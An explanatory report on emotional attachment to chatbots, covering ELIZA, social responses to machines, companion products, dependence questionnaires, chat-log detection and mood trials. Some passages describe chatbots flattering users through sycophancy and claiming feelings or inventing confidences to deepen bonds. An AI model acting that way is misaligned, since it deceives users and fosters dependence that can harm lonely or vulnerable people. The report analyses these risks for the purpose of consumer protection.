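# Emotional attachment to chatbots and consumer harm

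## What it means to become attached to a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language, by text or voice. Some people who talk to one regularly come to feel about it much as they would about a friend or partner. They look forward to the conversations, confide in it, and miss it when it is gone. Attachment means this kind of emotional bond, which may be harmless or helpful. Emotional dependence is a narrower term, for when a person needs the chatbot to manage their feelings and becomes distressed when it is unavailable. Companies now sell chatbots as friends and lovers, and people also form bonds with chatbots built for other purposes, so the subject concerns both psychology and consumer protection.

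### ELIZA and the people who confided in it

People confided in chatbots decades before anyone sold one as a companion. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the first famous chatbot, ELIZA. The user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a computer, and the program typed a reply.

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the program's method so that readers would stop being impressed by it. The program scanned each sentence for keywords, and each keyword came with templates. For the sentence "I am very unhappy these days," one template matched "I am" and treated the rest as a single block. A second rule attached that block to a stock opening to produce "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The rule worked the same way whatever the block contained. Other rules swapped pronouns, so that "my boyfriend made me come here"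 came back as "your boyfriend made you come here". If a sentence held no keyword, the program typed a filler remark or reused a line it had prepared from an earlier sentence. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) argue that ELIZA was a more sophisticated platform than its popular image suggests, but none of its rules had access to what a sentence meant.

Weizenbaum cast the program as a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking. The patient reads intelligence into the reply and keeps what Weizenbaum called a "sense of being heard and understood".

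In the best-known story about ELIZA, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few sentences to the program. She had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a machine. Berry and Ciston (2024), who compared the surviving versions of the story, note that later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" in ELIZA's published sample conversation, and that archive copies show someone tidied that conversation before publication. The evidence from the 1960s is therefore anecdotal, and some of it was edited. The secretary's request also doesn't establish that she thought the program understood her, since anyone typing something personal might want privacy. Weizenbaum nonetheless concluded in a 1976 book that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to credit a program with more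 understanding than it has is now called the ELIZA effect.

In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) traces the illusion to interpretation, the ordinary process by which people assign meaning to everything they meet, and denies that it involves any abnormal error. On this account, "delusional" is probably the wrong word. The distinction matters in practice because a notice that the user is talking to a computer would deal with most of the problem if only confused people bonded with machines, but well-informed users will also form the bond if it grows out of normal habits of conversation.

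### Why people respond socially to machines

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University proposed that people automatically apply social rules to computers, a theory known as "computers are social actors" (CASA). In their classic test of politeness, a desktop computer presented students with 20 facts, tested them, and displayed praise for its own performance as a tutor. Some students then rated the computer on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in the next room. Those who used the same machine gave higher ratings (5.6 against 4.5 on the study's index), much as people rate an interviewer more kindly when he asks about himself than when someone else asks about him. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants, compared with about 20 in the original comparison, and found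 an average rating of 5.7 in both groups.

Heyselaar suggests that people may treat a technology socially only while it is new to them, in which case chatbots could also lose the effect within a generation. Heyselaar also allows that people now assume all computers share data, so participants may have been polite on both machines. The failed replication is a good reason to doubt the strong version of the theory, that everybody responds socially to every machine. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because both teams deliberately kept social cues to a minimum. The computer's text referred to "this computer" and never to "I", used no names and expressed no emotion, whereas companion products say "I", use names and express emotion. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* expects the theory to hold for chatbots because they are still new and offer richer cues than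 a desktop computer. Conversation may itself be the main cue, since *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care* counts interactive language among the strongest triggers of social responses.

Knowing that the partner is a machine does not stop these responses. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* points out that a disclosure leaves the cues in place, although it may change how people interpret them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) reviews chatbot research from the perspective of relationship psychology and describes users who feel a connection while knowing that the chatbot is a machine. One wrote that the chatbot was an AI and this was an app, and yet "she does genuinely make me happy". The review also discusses a model in which people react in two steps. They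 first automatically treat the chatbot as human, then more slowly remember that it is a machine and feel less connected. According to this model, lonely people may skip the second step.

Psychologists call a one-sided bond parasocial. People form such bonds with celebrities, sports teams and characters in novels, none of whom know that the admirer exists. A bond with a chatbot is similar, with the large difference that the chatbot can give a fitting reply to what the user has just written. The influence is still lopsided, because the conversations may change the user's habits or moods, while the user's words change only the chatbot's replies and not the underlying system. The chatbot also has no needs that the user must meet, and it did not choose the user over anyone else. Smith and colleagues regard this missing give-and-take as the greatest difference from human relationships, greater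 than the lack of a body or the limits of memory.

### How a modern chatbot produces a reply

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's rules by hand, whereas a modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a program with a vast number of internal settings that developers adjust by training it on huge amounts of text. The model takes a passage of text and calculates how likely each possible next word is (strictly, each next word fragment, called a token). Software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the passage, and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The passage includes the conversation so far, so a reply can fit something the user typed twenty minutes earlier. Shrager likens language models to ELIZA because neither contains an explicit representation of meaning. Shrager also complained in 2024 that language models lose track of a conversation almost as quickly as ELIZA did, but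 that does not describe current models well.

A model straight from this training only continues text. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes what developers add: training to follow instructions, training on human preferences between replies, safety training, and finally the particular product's scripts and memory. Training on preferences tends to favour warm and deferential answers. This makes a chatbot pleasant to use, but it can also produce sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

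The sense of one continuous partner comes largely from that last layer, which includes persona, memory and voice. A persona is a block of instructions, normally hidden from the user, that gives the character a name, a history and a manner of speaking. The software places it in front of the model before every reply, which keeps the replies in character. Memory is also added to the text the model receives. If a user mentions on Monday that her sister has an operation on Thursday, the product stores a note and includes it on Friday, so the chatbot opens its reply by asking how the operation went. To her, it seems that a friend has kept her in mind all week. Replika users long complained of having to re-teach their chatbots basics such as their own names, but Smith and colleagues observed that memory was improving quickly by 2025. Voice adds an apparent gender, age and mood.

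*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) links cues such as the word "I" and references to past chats with the impression that a chatbot has intentions of its own. The researchers built a companion called Day and had 22 adults talk to it for a month. One participant concluded, "It has a mind of its own." But the researchers had written Day's goal for each conversation, which they disclosed only afterwards. Some participants felt empowered by the disclosure, while others felt it spoiled the experience.

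### Companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants

A companion chatbot is one that a company sells, or that people use, mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika, which launched in 2017, gives each user a single customisable partner, and its website advertises "the AI companion who cares". Character.AI offers a large cast of characters, many written by other users. XiaoIce is an older social chatbot from Microsoft, whose developers judged it partly by how long conversations lasted. Some people also turn to general-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, for comfort.

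Whether a chatbot is an assistant or a confidant depends as much on how people use it as on how it is designed. Li and colleagues describe people who begin with practical questions and drift into sharing their feelings, so a product sold as an assistant becomes a confidant for some users. Placement also matters. Snapchat's My AI, for example, is inside an app that people open to talk to friends. An assessor therefore has to look at what a person did with the product and can't rely much on its label.

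Therapeutic chatbots should be considered separately. Woebot, for example, delivered short structured exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Li and colleagues warn against applying evidence about such tools to open-ended companions, which have no treatment plan and no natural end point.

### How a bond usually develops

People often start using a chatbot casually. In one survey of 59 Replika users that Smith and colleagues review, about half had come out of curiosity or an interest in technology, and 24% wanted social support against loneliness. Users often begin confiding in the chatbot early, and in interviews they describe telling Replika secrets they had told no one else. This is understandable, since the chatbot is available at any hour and shows no sign of boredom or disapproval.

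Once a user has confided in a chatbot, the reply probably matters most. According to the intimacy process model, a standard account of human closeness, telling someone about oneself creates intimacy when the response makes the teller feel understood, validated and cared for. Because this depends on how the teller perceives the response, a chatbot's replies can create intimacy whether or not there is any understanding or care behind them. Many companion chatbots also show relationship-seeking behaviour, which means their replies build a personal bond, for instance by claiming feelings, offering made-up confidences or showing concern. These confidences invite the user to confide more, which deepens the exchange.

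With repetition, the conversations become a routine. Almost all of the 18 Replika users in one interview study had talked to it extensively at the start, some for hours at a time. Many people then use the chatbot less as it becomes predictable and there is less left to discover about it. Interviewees in a 12-week study described a "honeymoon period" followed by less contact, and in a two-week study of new users, average daily use fell from 20 minutes on the first day to about 10 from the third day onward.

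So escalation is not typical, at least among people whom researchers recruited to try a chatbot. These people may have had no need for one. In a survey of 92 people who had sought out a companion themselves, the relationship had already lasted almost six months on average, though surveys of current users miss everyone who quit. Some people who seek out a companion move from routine to reliance, where the chatbot becomes the first or only place they turn after a bad day. People stop at every point in this sequence, and the step from routine to reliance is the least well documented.

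### Attachment, and harm to consumers

Attachment by itself is not an injury. People grieve for characters in novels and talk to their dogs, and nobody treats this as a harm that needs a remedy. Users of companion chatbots describe rehearsing difficult conversations, exploring a sexual identity they were not ready to discuss with anyone they knew, and trying things that social anxiety had kept them from doing. "I blossomed after I met my Replika," one said. These self-reports come from people who kept using the product, so they cannot show how common such benefits are, but they are enough to rule out treating attachment itself as the harm.

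Attachment gives a person more to lose, and it gives the company that controls the chatbot more influence over that person. The clearest consumer harm is financial. Some products charge a continuing subscription for longer or more complex conversations, and a customer who would miss the chatbot as a friend would find it hard to cancel. Harm from time spent is harder to judge. An evening the user enjoyed with a chatbot may be a loss if it displaced sleep, work or time with other people, but not merely because it was spent with a chatbot.

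Privacy is at stake because the product works by drawing out and storing secrets, such as a user's sexual orientation or thoughts of suicide. Smith and colleagues report that people worry less about privacy when a chatbot seems more human, so users may become less cautious just as their disclosures become more sensitive. Deception can concern what the chatbot is, as when its replies profess love or its advertising promises care. It can also concern who reads the conversations or whether the service will exist next year, and users who know the chatbot is software can still be misled about those things. Psychological injury covers distress that a bad reply makes worse, withdrawal from other people, and grief when a company alters or closes the chatbot.

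Complaints about chatbots tend to describe a lonely person who talked to one for months and is now worse off. That story contains several claims, and any of them can be false even if the others are true. For example, lonely people may seek out chatbots, so loneliness among users does not show that the chatbot caused it. An assessor does best to take the questions in this order, since most of the later ones depend on the answer to an earlier one.

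1. Is the person attached, emotionally dependent, or caught in problematic use, meaning compulsive use that continues although it damages health, relationships or daily life?
2. Does talking to the chatbot change how the person feels at the time, and in which direction?
3. What do weeks or months of use do, compared with what would have happened without the chatbot?
4. If there is an effect, which feature of the product causes it? A persona, a memory function and a sycophantic model call for different remedies.
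5. Which users does it affect, and how badly? A small average effect can hide serious damage to a few people.
6. What did those users lose, including anything they lost when the company changed, closed or sold the service?
7. Does the law treat that loss as a wrong, either under general consumer protection or under newer rules for companion chatbots?
8. Which change to the product would reduce the dependence and still leave people the comfort they came for?

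## How to tell attachment from dependence

Attached and dependent users look much alike. Both talk to the chatbot most days, turn to it when they are upset, and would be sorry to lose it. To tell them apart, an assessor needs evidence of whether the user needs the chatbot and is harmed by using it, but most available measures record fondness better than need or harm.

### Four conditions that can occur separately

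Psychologists recognise attachment by four markers, which *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) applies to companion chatbots. The person wants to stay close to the other party, feels distress at separation, turns to it for comfort (a "safe haven"), and draws enough security from it to do other things (a "secure base"). De Freitas finds signs of all four among users, though the evidence is weakest for the secure base. Separation distress, meaning sadness or anxiety when conversations end or access is lost, is part of any attachment, including a child's to a parent. Grief over a lost chatbot therefore does not show that the user was dependent on it.

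A person who is dependent on a chatbot needs it, so losing it leaves them unable to cope as well as sad. Problematic use means losing control over use, with damage as a result. Loneliness is a gap between the social contact someone wants and the contact they have, and it need not involve a chatbot.

Each of the four can occur alone. A happily married man may be fond of his Replika character and have no trouble doing without it. A student may be unable to calm down before an exam without ChatGPT but feel no affection for it. Someone else may lose sleep every night to an adventure story on Character.AI without caring about any of the characters. And a lonely person may try a companion chatbot, find it dull and delete it.

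### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. Robinson and Berridge published the theory behind this distinction in 1993 and reassessed it in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). They propose that the brain's dopamine system produces wanting but not liking, and that drugs make this system lastingly oversensitive in some vulnerable people. These people increasingly crave the drug without enjoying it more. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* explains that wanting and liking normally rise and fall together, and that addiction is the best-known exception.

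The warning sign of dependence is wanting that rises while liking falls. Strong wanting alone is no cause for concern. *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"* points out that many people engage in potentially addictive behaviours without coming to harm. When wanting and liking move together, people tend to stop doing things they no longer enjoy. Once the two separate, losing enjoyment no longer leads them to stop, so a company can't cite hours of use as proof that its customers are getting something they value.

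*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tracked liking and wanting in about 2,000 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. It measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by separation distress. Both rose in 45% of participants and fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the paper describes as a signal of dependency forming.

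The 23% figure is easy to overinterpret because it reflects the direction of change, not its size. A person who went from hardly sad to slightly sad could count. Separation distress also rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and ordinary attachment would produce that too. Kirk and colleagues note that excitement fades in good marriages while the attachment deepens. They worried because participants also felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, which doesn't fit a maturing relationship. The pattern is a good reason to look more closely at someone, but it isn't enough for a diagnosis.

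### What the questionnaires measure

Most research on dependence relies on questionnaires, and their names don't reliably indicate their content. The table gives a sample item from each of the main ones.

| Instrument | Sample item | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA loneliness scale, short form | "I lack companionship" | 8 items, from 1 (never) to 4 (often); total 8 to 32, higher is lonelier |
| Lubben social network scale, short form | How many friends could you call on for help? | 6 items, from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more); total 0 to 30, below 12 suggests isolation |
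| Affective Dependence Scale, adapted to chatbots | "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" | Agreement from 1 to 5 |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | "I suffer from sleep deprivation due to excessive use of AI chatbots" | 11 items in the original; agreement on a 4- or 5-point scale in later studies |
| LLM-D12 | "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" | Two sets of 6 items; agreement from 1 to 6 |
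| HAABI | "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me" | 20 items in four groups; agreement from 1 to 5, averaged |

The two social scales predate modern chatbots and don't mention them. The UCLA scale measures how lonely someone feels, while the Lubben scale counts relatives and friends, so a person who is content with few contacts would score well on the first and badly on the second. Both have been used for decades. Scores on the eight-item UCLA scale closely track those on the original 20-item version, and the Lubben scale's developers tested its short form on older people in three European countries. The scales show whether someone's human relationships are healthy, which matters for judging harm, but they can't detect dependence. UCLA scores are also harder to interpret now, because a person who counts a chatbot as companionship may report less loneliness without having met anybody.

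Affective-dependence scales come from research on relationships between people, and researchers adapt them by swapping in the word "chatbot". The adapted items sometimes fit awkwardly. One describes unbearable emptiness when a chatbot "distances itself", which chatbots mostly don't do. Evidence that the original scale worked for couples isn't enough to show that the adapted version works for chatbot users.

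The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale follows psychiatric criteria for addiction, such as preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) used ten items adapted from it and reports a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.87 out of a maximum of 1. Alpha reflects how consistently people answer the items, but doesn't show that the items measure the right thing. The average score was 1.62 out of 5, so most people scored near the bottom of the scale, where it can't distinguish between them. The same participants averaged 2.68 on using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties, so turning to a chatbot for comfort was evidently much more common than using it compulsively.

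Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, criticise this family of scales for giving different kinds of reliance a single severity score. Someone who uses a chatbot intensively for work and someone who uses it to relieve loneliness can get the same score. The LLM-D12, which they translated, has separate items for instrumental dependency (reliance for tasks and decisions) and relationship dependency. In a sample of 386 Spanish users who used a language model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one, each set of items was internally consistent, with reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.85.

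That is an improvement, but "relationship dependency" is a misleading label for the second set of items. They include sharing details of one's private life and treating the chatbot as a companion, which are signs of attachment as this report uses the term. Tran and colleagues do say that dependency in their sense need not imply dysfunction. A complaint that quotes a score from this scale should also quote the items.

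The Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) makes no claim to measure dependence. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 people with emotional ties to a chatbot, turned their words into items, and tested these on 673 Chinese users. They used factor analysis, a technique that groups items people tend to answer alike, on half of the users who described a bond, then checked the result on the other half. Twenty items survived, in four groups:

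- emotional realism, the sense that the connection is genuine and mutual
- separation anxiety, including heartbreak if an update made the chatbot forget the user
- emotional investment, such as confiding in the chatbot or comforting it when it seems upset
- romantic intimacy

The scale's reliability was high (0.905). People who called their chatbot a tool or assistant averaged 2.23, those who called it a confidant 3.59, and those who called it a friend, partner or relative 4.17. These differences are not surprising, since someone who has just described a chatbot as a partner will presumably agree that the connection is mutual. More usefully, scores correlated more strongly with the share of a person's conversations that were emotional (0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match) than with daily time spent (0.27).

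None of the 20 items on Chen and colleagues' scale concerns lost sleep, failed attempts to cut down, or whether anything else can comfort the person. High scorers tended to say that the chatbot made their lives more meaningful and hopeful. The researchers dropped every reverse-worded item because those items clustered by their wording. As a result, a respondent who agrees with everything will score as deeply bonded. The sample was young, averaging 23, and the scale still needs testing outside China.

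### When people call themselves dependent

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by asking people directly whether they are dependent. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues did this in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, released in August 2026, and compared the answers with existing scales. They used an intern newsletter and the survey platform Prolific to recruit 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent and 216 did not.

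People who described themselves as dependent had overall scores on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale, as did everyone else. However, individual items correlated moderately with self-rated dependence.

| Item | Correlation with self-rated dependence | Median, dependent group | Median, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always needs chatbots to be available (1–5) | 0.50 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Becomes fully absorbed when using one (1–4) | 0.46 | 3 | 1 |
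| Uneasy, anxious or upset when unable to use one (1–4) | 0.46 | 2 | 1 |
| Could not bear to lose access (1–5) | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| Thinks they are emotionally dependent (1–5) | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |

Frequency of use had the strongest link to dependence (0.53). The dependent group typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week. Session length had only a weak link (0.17).

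Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't match people's experience and need to be rebuilt around it. Given the numbers, it seems at least as likely to me that the participants meant something different by "dependent". They wrote mostly about schoolwork, coding and decisions, and about skills they felt they were losing. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. The questionnaire also included a reminder that one can be "dependent" on glasses, which invites a harmless sense of the term. If so, the low scores for emotional dependence were correct, and it would be a mistake to treat a "yes" to the direct question as evidence of it.

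A few answers did fit the narrower definition. One participant described having to talk to a chatbot to feel better whenever a big emotion such as anxiety came up. This person used a general-purpose assistant, so emotional dependence does not require a product designed for it.

### Reading dependence from chat logs

A company holds its users' conversations and could in principle search them for signs of dependence. Nguyen, Li and colleagues published a taxonomy for this purpose in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (November 2026). They define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for support and for help in managing feelings, which they don't consider a problem in itself. It becomes overreliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy. They list relational harm separately, as a bad outcome that arises from the conversations or the relationship.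 This separation is sensible because it leaves open whether overreliance leads to harm.

The researchers coded 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. Of these histories, 63% contained at least one of the taxonomy's 14 behaviours related to overreliance, and 10.5% contained a relational harm.

The two most common behaviours by far were sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion. Most attached users do both, so it would be a mistake to report that 63% of users were overreliant. Emotional dependence on the AI appeared in 16 of the histories, but the researchers define it broadly enough to include a user saying that a conversation brought relief. Signs of withdrawal from other people or of compulsive use were rare. Users said five times that they had less need to talk to other people, and only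 once that they kept returning despite trying to stop. Nguyen and colleagues agree that no single behaviour establishes overreliance, and suggest looking for recurring combinations.

There is also some double counting. The list of behaviours includes emotional dependence on the AI, and the list of harms includes dependency, so their appearing together 11 times is weak evidence that one leads to the other.

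Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three openly available language models could detect the behaviours automatically. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of true cases it catches with the share of its detections that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one setup reached their threshold of 0.70 and a second threshold for balanced performance. Detection of claims that the chatbot was uniquely understanding or irreplaceable reached 0.957. The other two behaviours, compulsive return and reduced need for other people, are the ones an assessor would most want to catch, but no setup detected a single case of either. The data contained only one example of the first and five of the second, so this is weak evidence about the models' ability to detect them.

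These scores would fall in ordinary use because true cases are much rarer there. In the test sets, one message in five was a true case, while in the full collection, claims of exclusivity appeared in 16 of 12,726 user messages. If a detector caught 90% of true cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, about four in five of the messages it flagged in the test sets would be true cases. In the full collection, it would flag roughly 14 messages correctly and 635 wrongly.

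### Weighing the evidence about one person

Self-report is the only direct evidence of how someone feels when the chatbot is gone. However, some people are too embarrassed to answer accurately, people use "dependent" to mean different things, and many survey items require them to predict how they would feel about a loss they have never experienced.

Behaviour is harder to fake than self-reports. Kirk and colleagues let participants spend their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the trial, and those who did had reported more separation distress. But the motive for a behaviour is rarely clear, and some participants may have said goodbye out of politeness. Usage records show how often someone returns, but not whether they tried to stay away.

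Chat logs record a person's own words at the time, but they omit a missed shift or a neglected friend unless the user mentions it. They may also be too short to show a pattern. Among the donated histories with usable dates, half covered less than about three hours from first message to last.

An invented case shows how these sources can mislead. Maya and Tom each spend 90 minutes a day with a companion chatbot. Maya calls her chatbot her boyfriend, tells him about her day and would be heartbroken if he forgot her. Tom isn't especially fond of his. He opens the app for a few minutes whenever he feels panic rising, and he does this more often than he used to, even though the conversations have lately bored him.

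One Friday the service goes down for the weekend. Maya is miserable that evening and complains to her sister on the phone, but goes swimming on Saturday as planned. Tom can't calm himself. He keeps trying the app through the night, and when a friend offers to come over, he says it wouldn't help. On Monday he gets to work on time.

Maya is attached to the chatbot and Tom is dependent on it, though they spend the same total time using it. Maya would score higher on the HAABI, and a chat-log detector would probably flag her more often, because she is the one who says affectionate things. Both would truthfully agree that they feel upset when they can't use the chatbot. Tom would rightly get a low score for problematic use, because his job and friendships are intact. His score would rise if he started missing work and still couldn't cut down.

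The most informative questions are about the last time the chatbot was unavailable: what the person did, how long they took to settle, and whether anything else helped. An outage or a lost phone is a small natural experiment that is easy to ask about.

### Whether addiction language turns affection into a disease

Some psychologists object to describing chatbot use in terms borrowed from drug addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux argued in 2025 that people are not becoming "AIholic", and Milton and colleagues share their worry that such terms will make ordinary behaviour look like illness. The scales used to measure dependence give this objection some support. Milton and colleagues' own measure of emotional dependence includes the item "I would like to make friends with AI chatbots", so a friendly disposition counts towards a diagnosis-like score. Nguyen and colleagues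 add that any line between healthy and unhealthy reliance depends on assumptions about how people ought to find comfort. Wrongly labelling someone as dependent could disrupt a relationship that they find supportive and have few alternatives to.

Some chatbot users lose sleep, hide their use and fail to cut down, and we would neglect them if we had no word for this. The questionnaire items about these problems don't mention affection. De Freitas makes a similar distinction, calling for measures against dysfunctional attachment while accepting that attachment can be beneficial.

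I think the objection is a good reason to avoid the word "addiction", but not to reject the idea of problematic use. The theory of liking and wanting rests on lasting changes in the brain, whereas Kirk and colleagues measured ratings on a screen. They also found that the most intensely relationship-seeking chatbot produced less attachment than a moderate one, while with drugs a larger dose usually deepens dependence. But a consumer who lost a job or a term's study to compulsive use has been harmed whether or not psychiatrists recognise a disorder. A complaint can describe the damage and the failed attempts to stop, and leave the diagnosis to a clinician.

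## How to test whether a chatbot changes a person's mood

To test whether a chatbot changes people's moods, researchers ask people how they feel, have some talk to a chatbot while the rest do something else, and then ask again. They need the comparison because users who say a chatbot cheers them up may be right, but can't know how they would have felt if they had spent that time without it. Many researchers measure valence, or how positive or negative a person feels at that moment, with questions such as "How happy are you right now?" Others ask how lonely the person feels.

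To test whether a chatbot changes people's mood, researchers need to run a randomised controlled trial, in which they assign people by chance either to talk to the chatbot or to join a comparison group. If participants chose for themselves, those who picked the chatbot might be lonelier or keener on technology than the rest, and a difference in mood afterwards could have been there from the start. With random assignment and enough participants, the groups should start out alike. Anything else that changes mood, such as relief at finishing a questionnaire, should then affect both groups about equally.

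### The Facebook experiment

The most notorious mood experiment tested Facebook's news feed rather than a chatbot. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users. It withheld some posts containing positive words from one group and some posts containing negative words from another, while comparison groups lost posts at random. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, counted the emotional words in these users' own posts and published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and very slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts shifted the opposite way.

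Researchers often express such differences as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The largest effect in the Facebook experiment was 0.02. Word counts are also an unreliable measure of feelings, since someone whose friends all seem gloomy may tactfully keep good news to herself.

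Facebook never asked these users to take part. The researchers argued in their 2014 paper that users had consented by accepting the site's data use policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had collected the data itself. After a public outcry, the journal issued an "expression of concern" about informed consent and the lack of a way to opt out, although it accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on human research. Defenders replied that Facebook adjusted its feeds all the time for commercial reasons, and that the public knew about this adjustment only because the researchers had published it. A company that tests two chatbot personas on its customers faces much the same questions about consent and ethical review.

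A tiny average effect can still matter when a product has millions of users. Suppose that mood follows a bell curve and that the lowest 5% of people count as distressed. If everybody's mood drops by 0.02 standard deviations, the distressed share rises to about 5.2%. That change would be too small for a clinic to notice, but among 10 million users it is roughly 20,000 more distressed people. This estimate assumes that the drop is the same for everyone and that it lasts, and an experiment that alters people's feeds for a week doesn't establish either. Tiny effects are also the easiest to produce by accident, because a slight flaw in how researchers assign people to groups or measure their mood can create a difference of the same size.

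### Choosing what to compare the chatbot with

The comparison condition largely determines what an experiment can show. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. The chatbot was a friendly character called Jessie, built on an early OpenAI model.

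| What participants did | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talked to the chatbot, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talked to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Used YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Did nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot's advantage over doing nothing is almost 12 points, but about two-fifths of that gap arose because sitting alone without a phone made people lonelier. Its advantage over YouTube is under 4 points, and it has no advantage over a person. An advertiser, a critic and a neutral reviewer could each accurately quote a different one of these figures.

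For most purposes, YouTube is the fairest of the three comparisons, since a bored or lonely person with a phone is more likely to watch something than to do nothing. The human comparison matters when the concern is that chatbots replace people, although the human here was a stranger doing a paid task, not a friend. The groups were also small, so similar results for the chatbot and the human don't rule out a real difference between them. The largest drop in loneliness, among people who thought the chatbot was human, deserves the least weight. De Freitas and colleagues kept only the 37% who believed the story, so that group was no longer random, and its members were the loneliest at the start.

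Two other comparisons isolate particular ingredients. Comparing the chatbot with journaling tests whether putting feelings into words is enough, without a reply. Comparing it with a plainer chatbot tests what warmth adds to typing at a machine. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, warn that trials often compare an engaging chatbot with something dull like a leaflet. This inflates the apparent benefit, because the chatbot group also gets more attention and has higher hopes. Conversely, a comparison that contains the helpful ingredient will hide a real effect.

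### Whether feeling heard explains the relief

De Freitas and colleagues used plainer chatbots in a later experiment with 1,381 people. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4 with different instructions. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points. A formal assistant that helped with any topic but offered no emotional response reduced it by 2.1 points. A third chatbot, which answered only questions about grammar, unit conversion and basic arithmetic, left it about the same.

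Participants also rated how much they felt heard, with items such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". The average ratings were 71 out of 100 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited chatbot. In a statistical model, feeling heard accounted for more than twice as much of the companion's advantage over the assistant as competence did. This fits the intimacy process model, in which closeness depends on how the speaker perceives the response.

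The experiment gives stronger evidence that the friendly design works than that it works by making people feel heard. People rated their loneliness and how heard they felt at the end of the same session, so someone cheered up by the chat for another reason might have answered both questions generously. The designs also differed in more than empathy. For example, the companion had a name, while users of the assistant waited under a notice saying "Processing your request, please wait". The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), adds that two of the more obvious alternative explanations, self-disclosure and distraction, don't account for the effect on their own.

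### Happiness after a chatbot and after a journal

Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared chatbot conversations with journaling in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*. They recruited Americans through Prolific. In the chatbot group, 334 people each had three conversations of about five minutes with GPT-4, on topics drawn at random. In the journaling group, 193 people wrote for about a minute on each topic in turn. Twelve topics had the same wording for both groups and ranged from gratitude and a perfect day to guilt, depression and hurt feelings. Participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100 after every conversation or entry. GPT-4 had hidden instructions to be "empathic and therapeutic", so the results may not hold for a chatbot with a different manner.

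People were happier after using the chatbot than after journaling on nine of the twelve topics, and the advantage was greatest for the most negative ones. Heffner and colleagues ranked the topics by how happy the journal writers felt afterwards, with gratitude first and hurt feelings last. After adjusting for age, gender, education and symptoms of depression, they estimated almost no advantage for gratitude and an advantage of about 18 points for hurt feelings.

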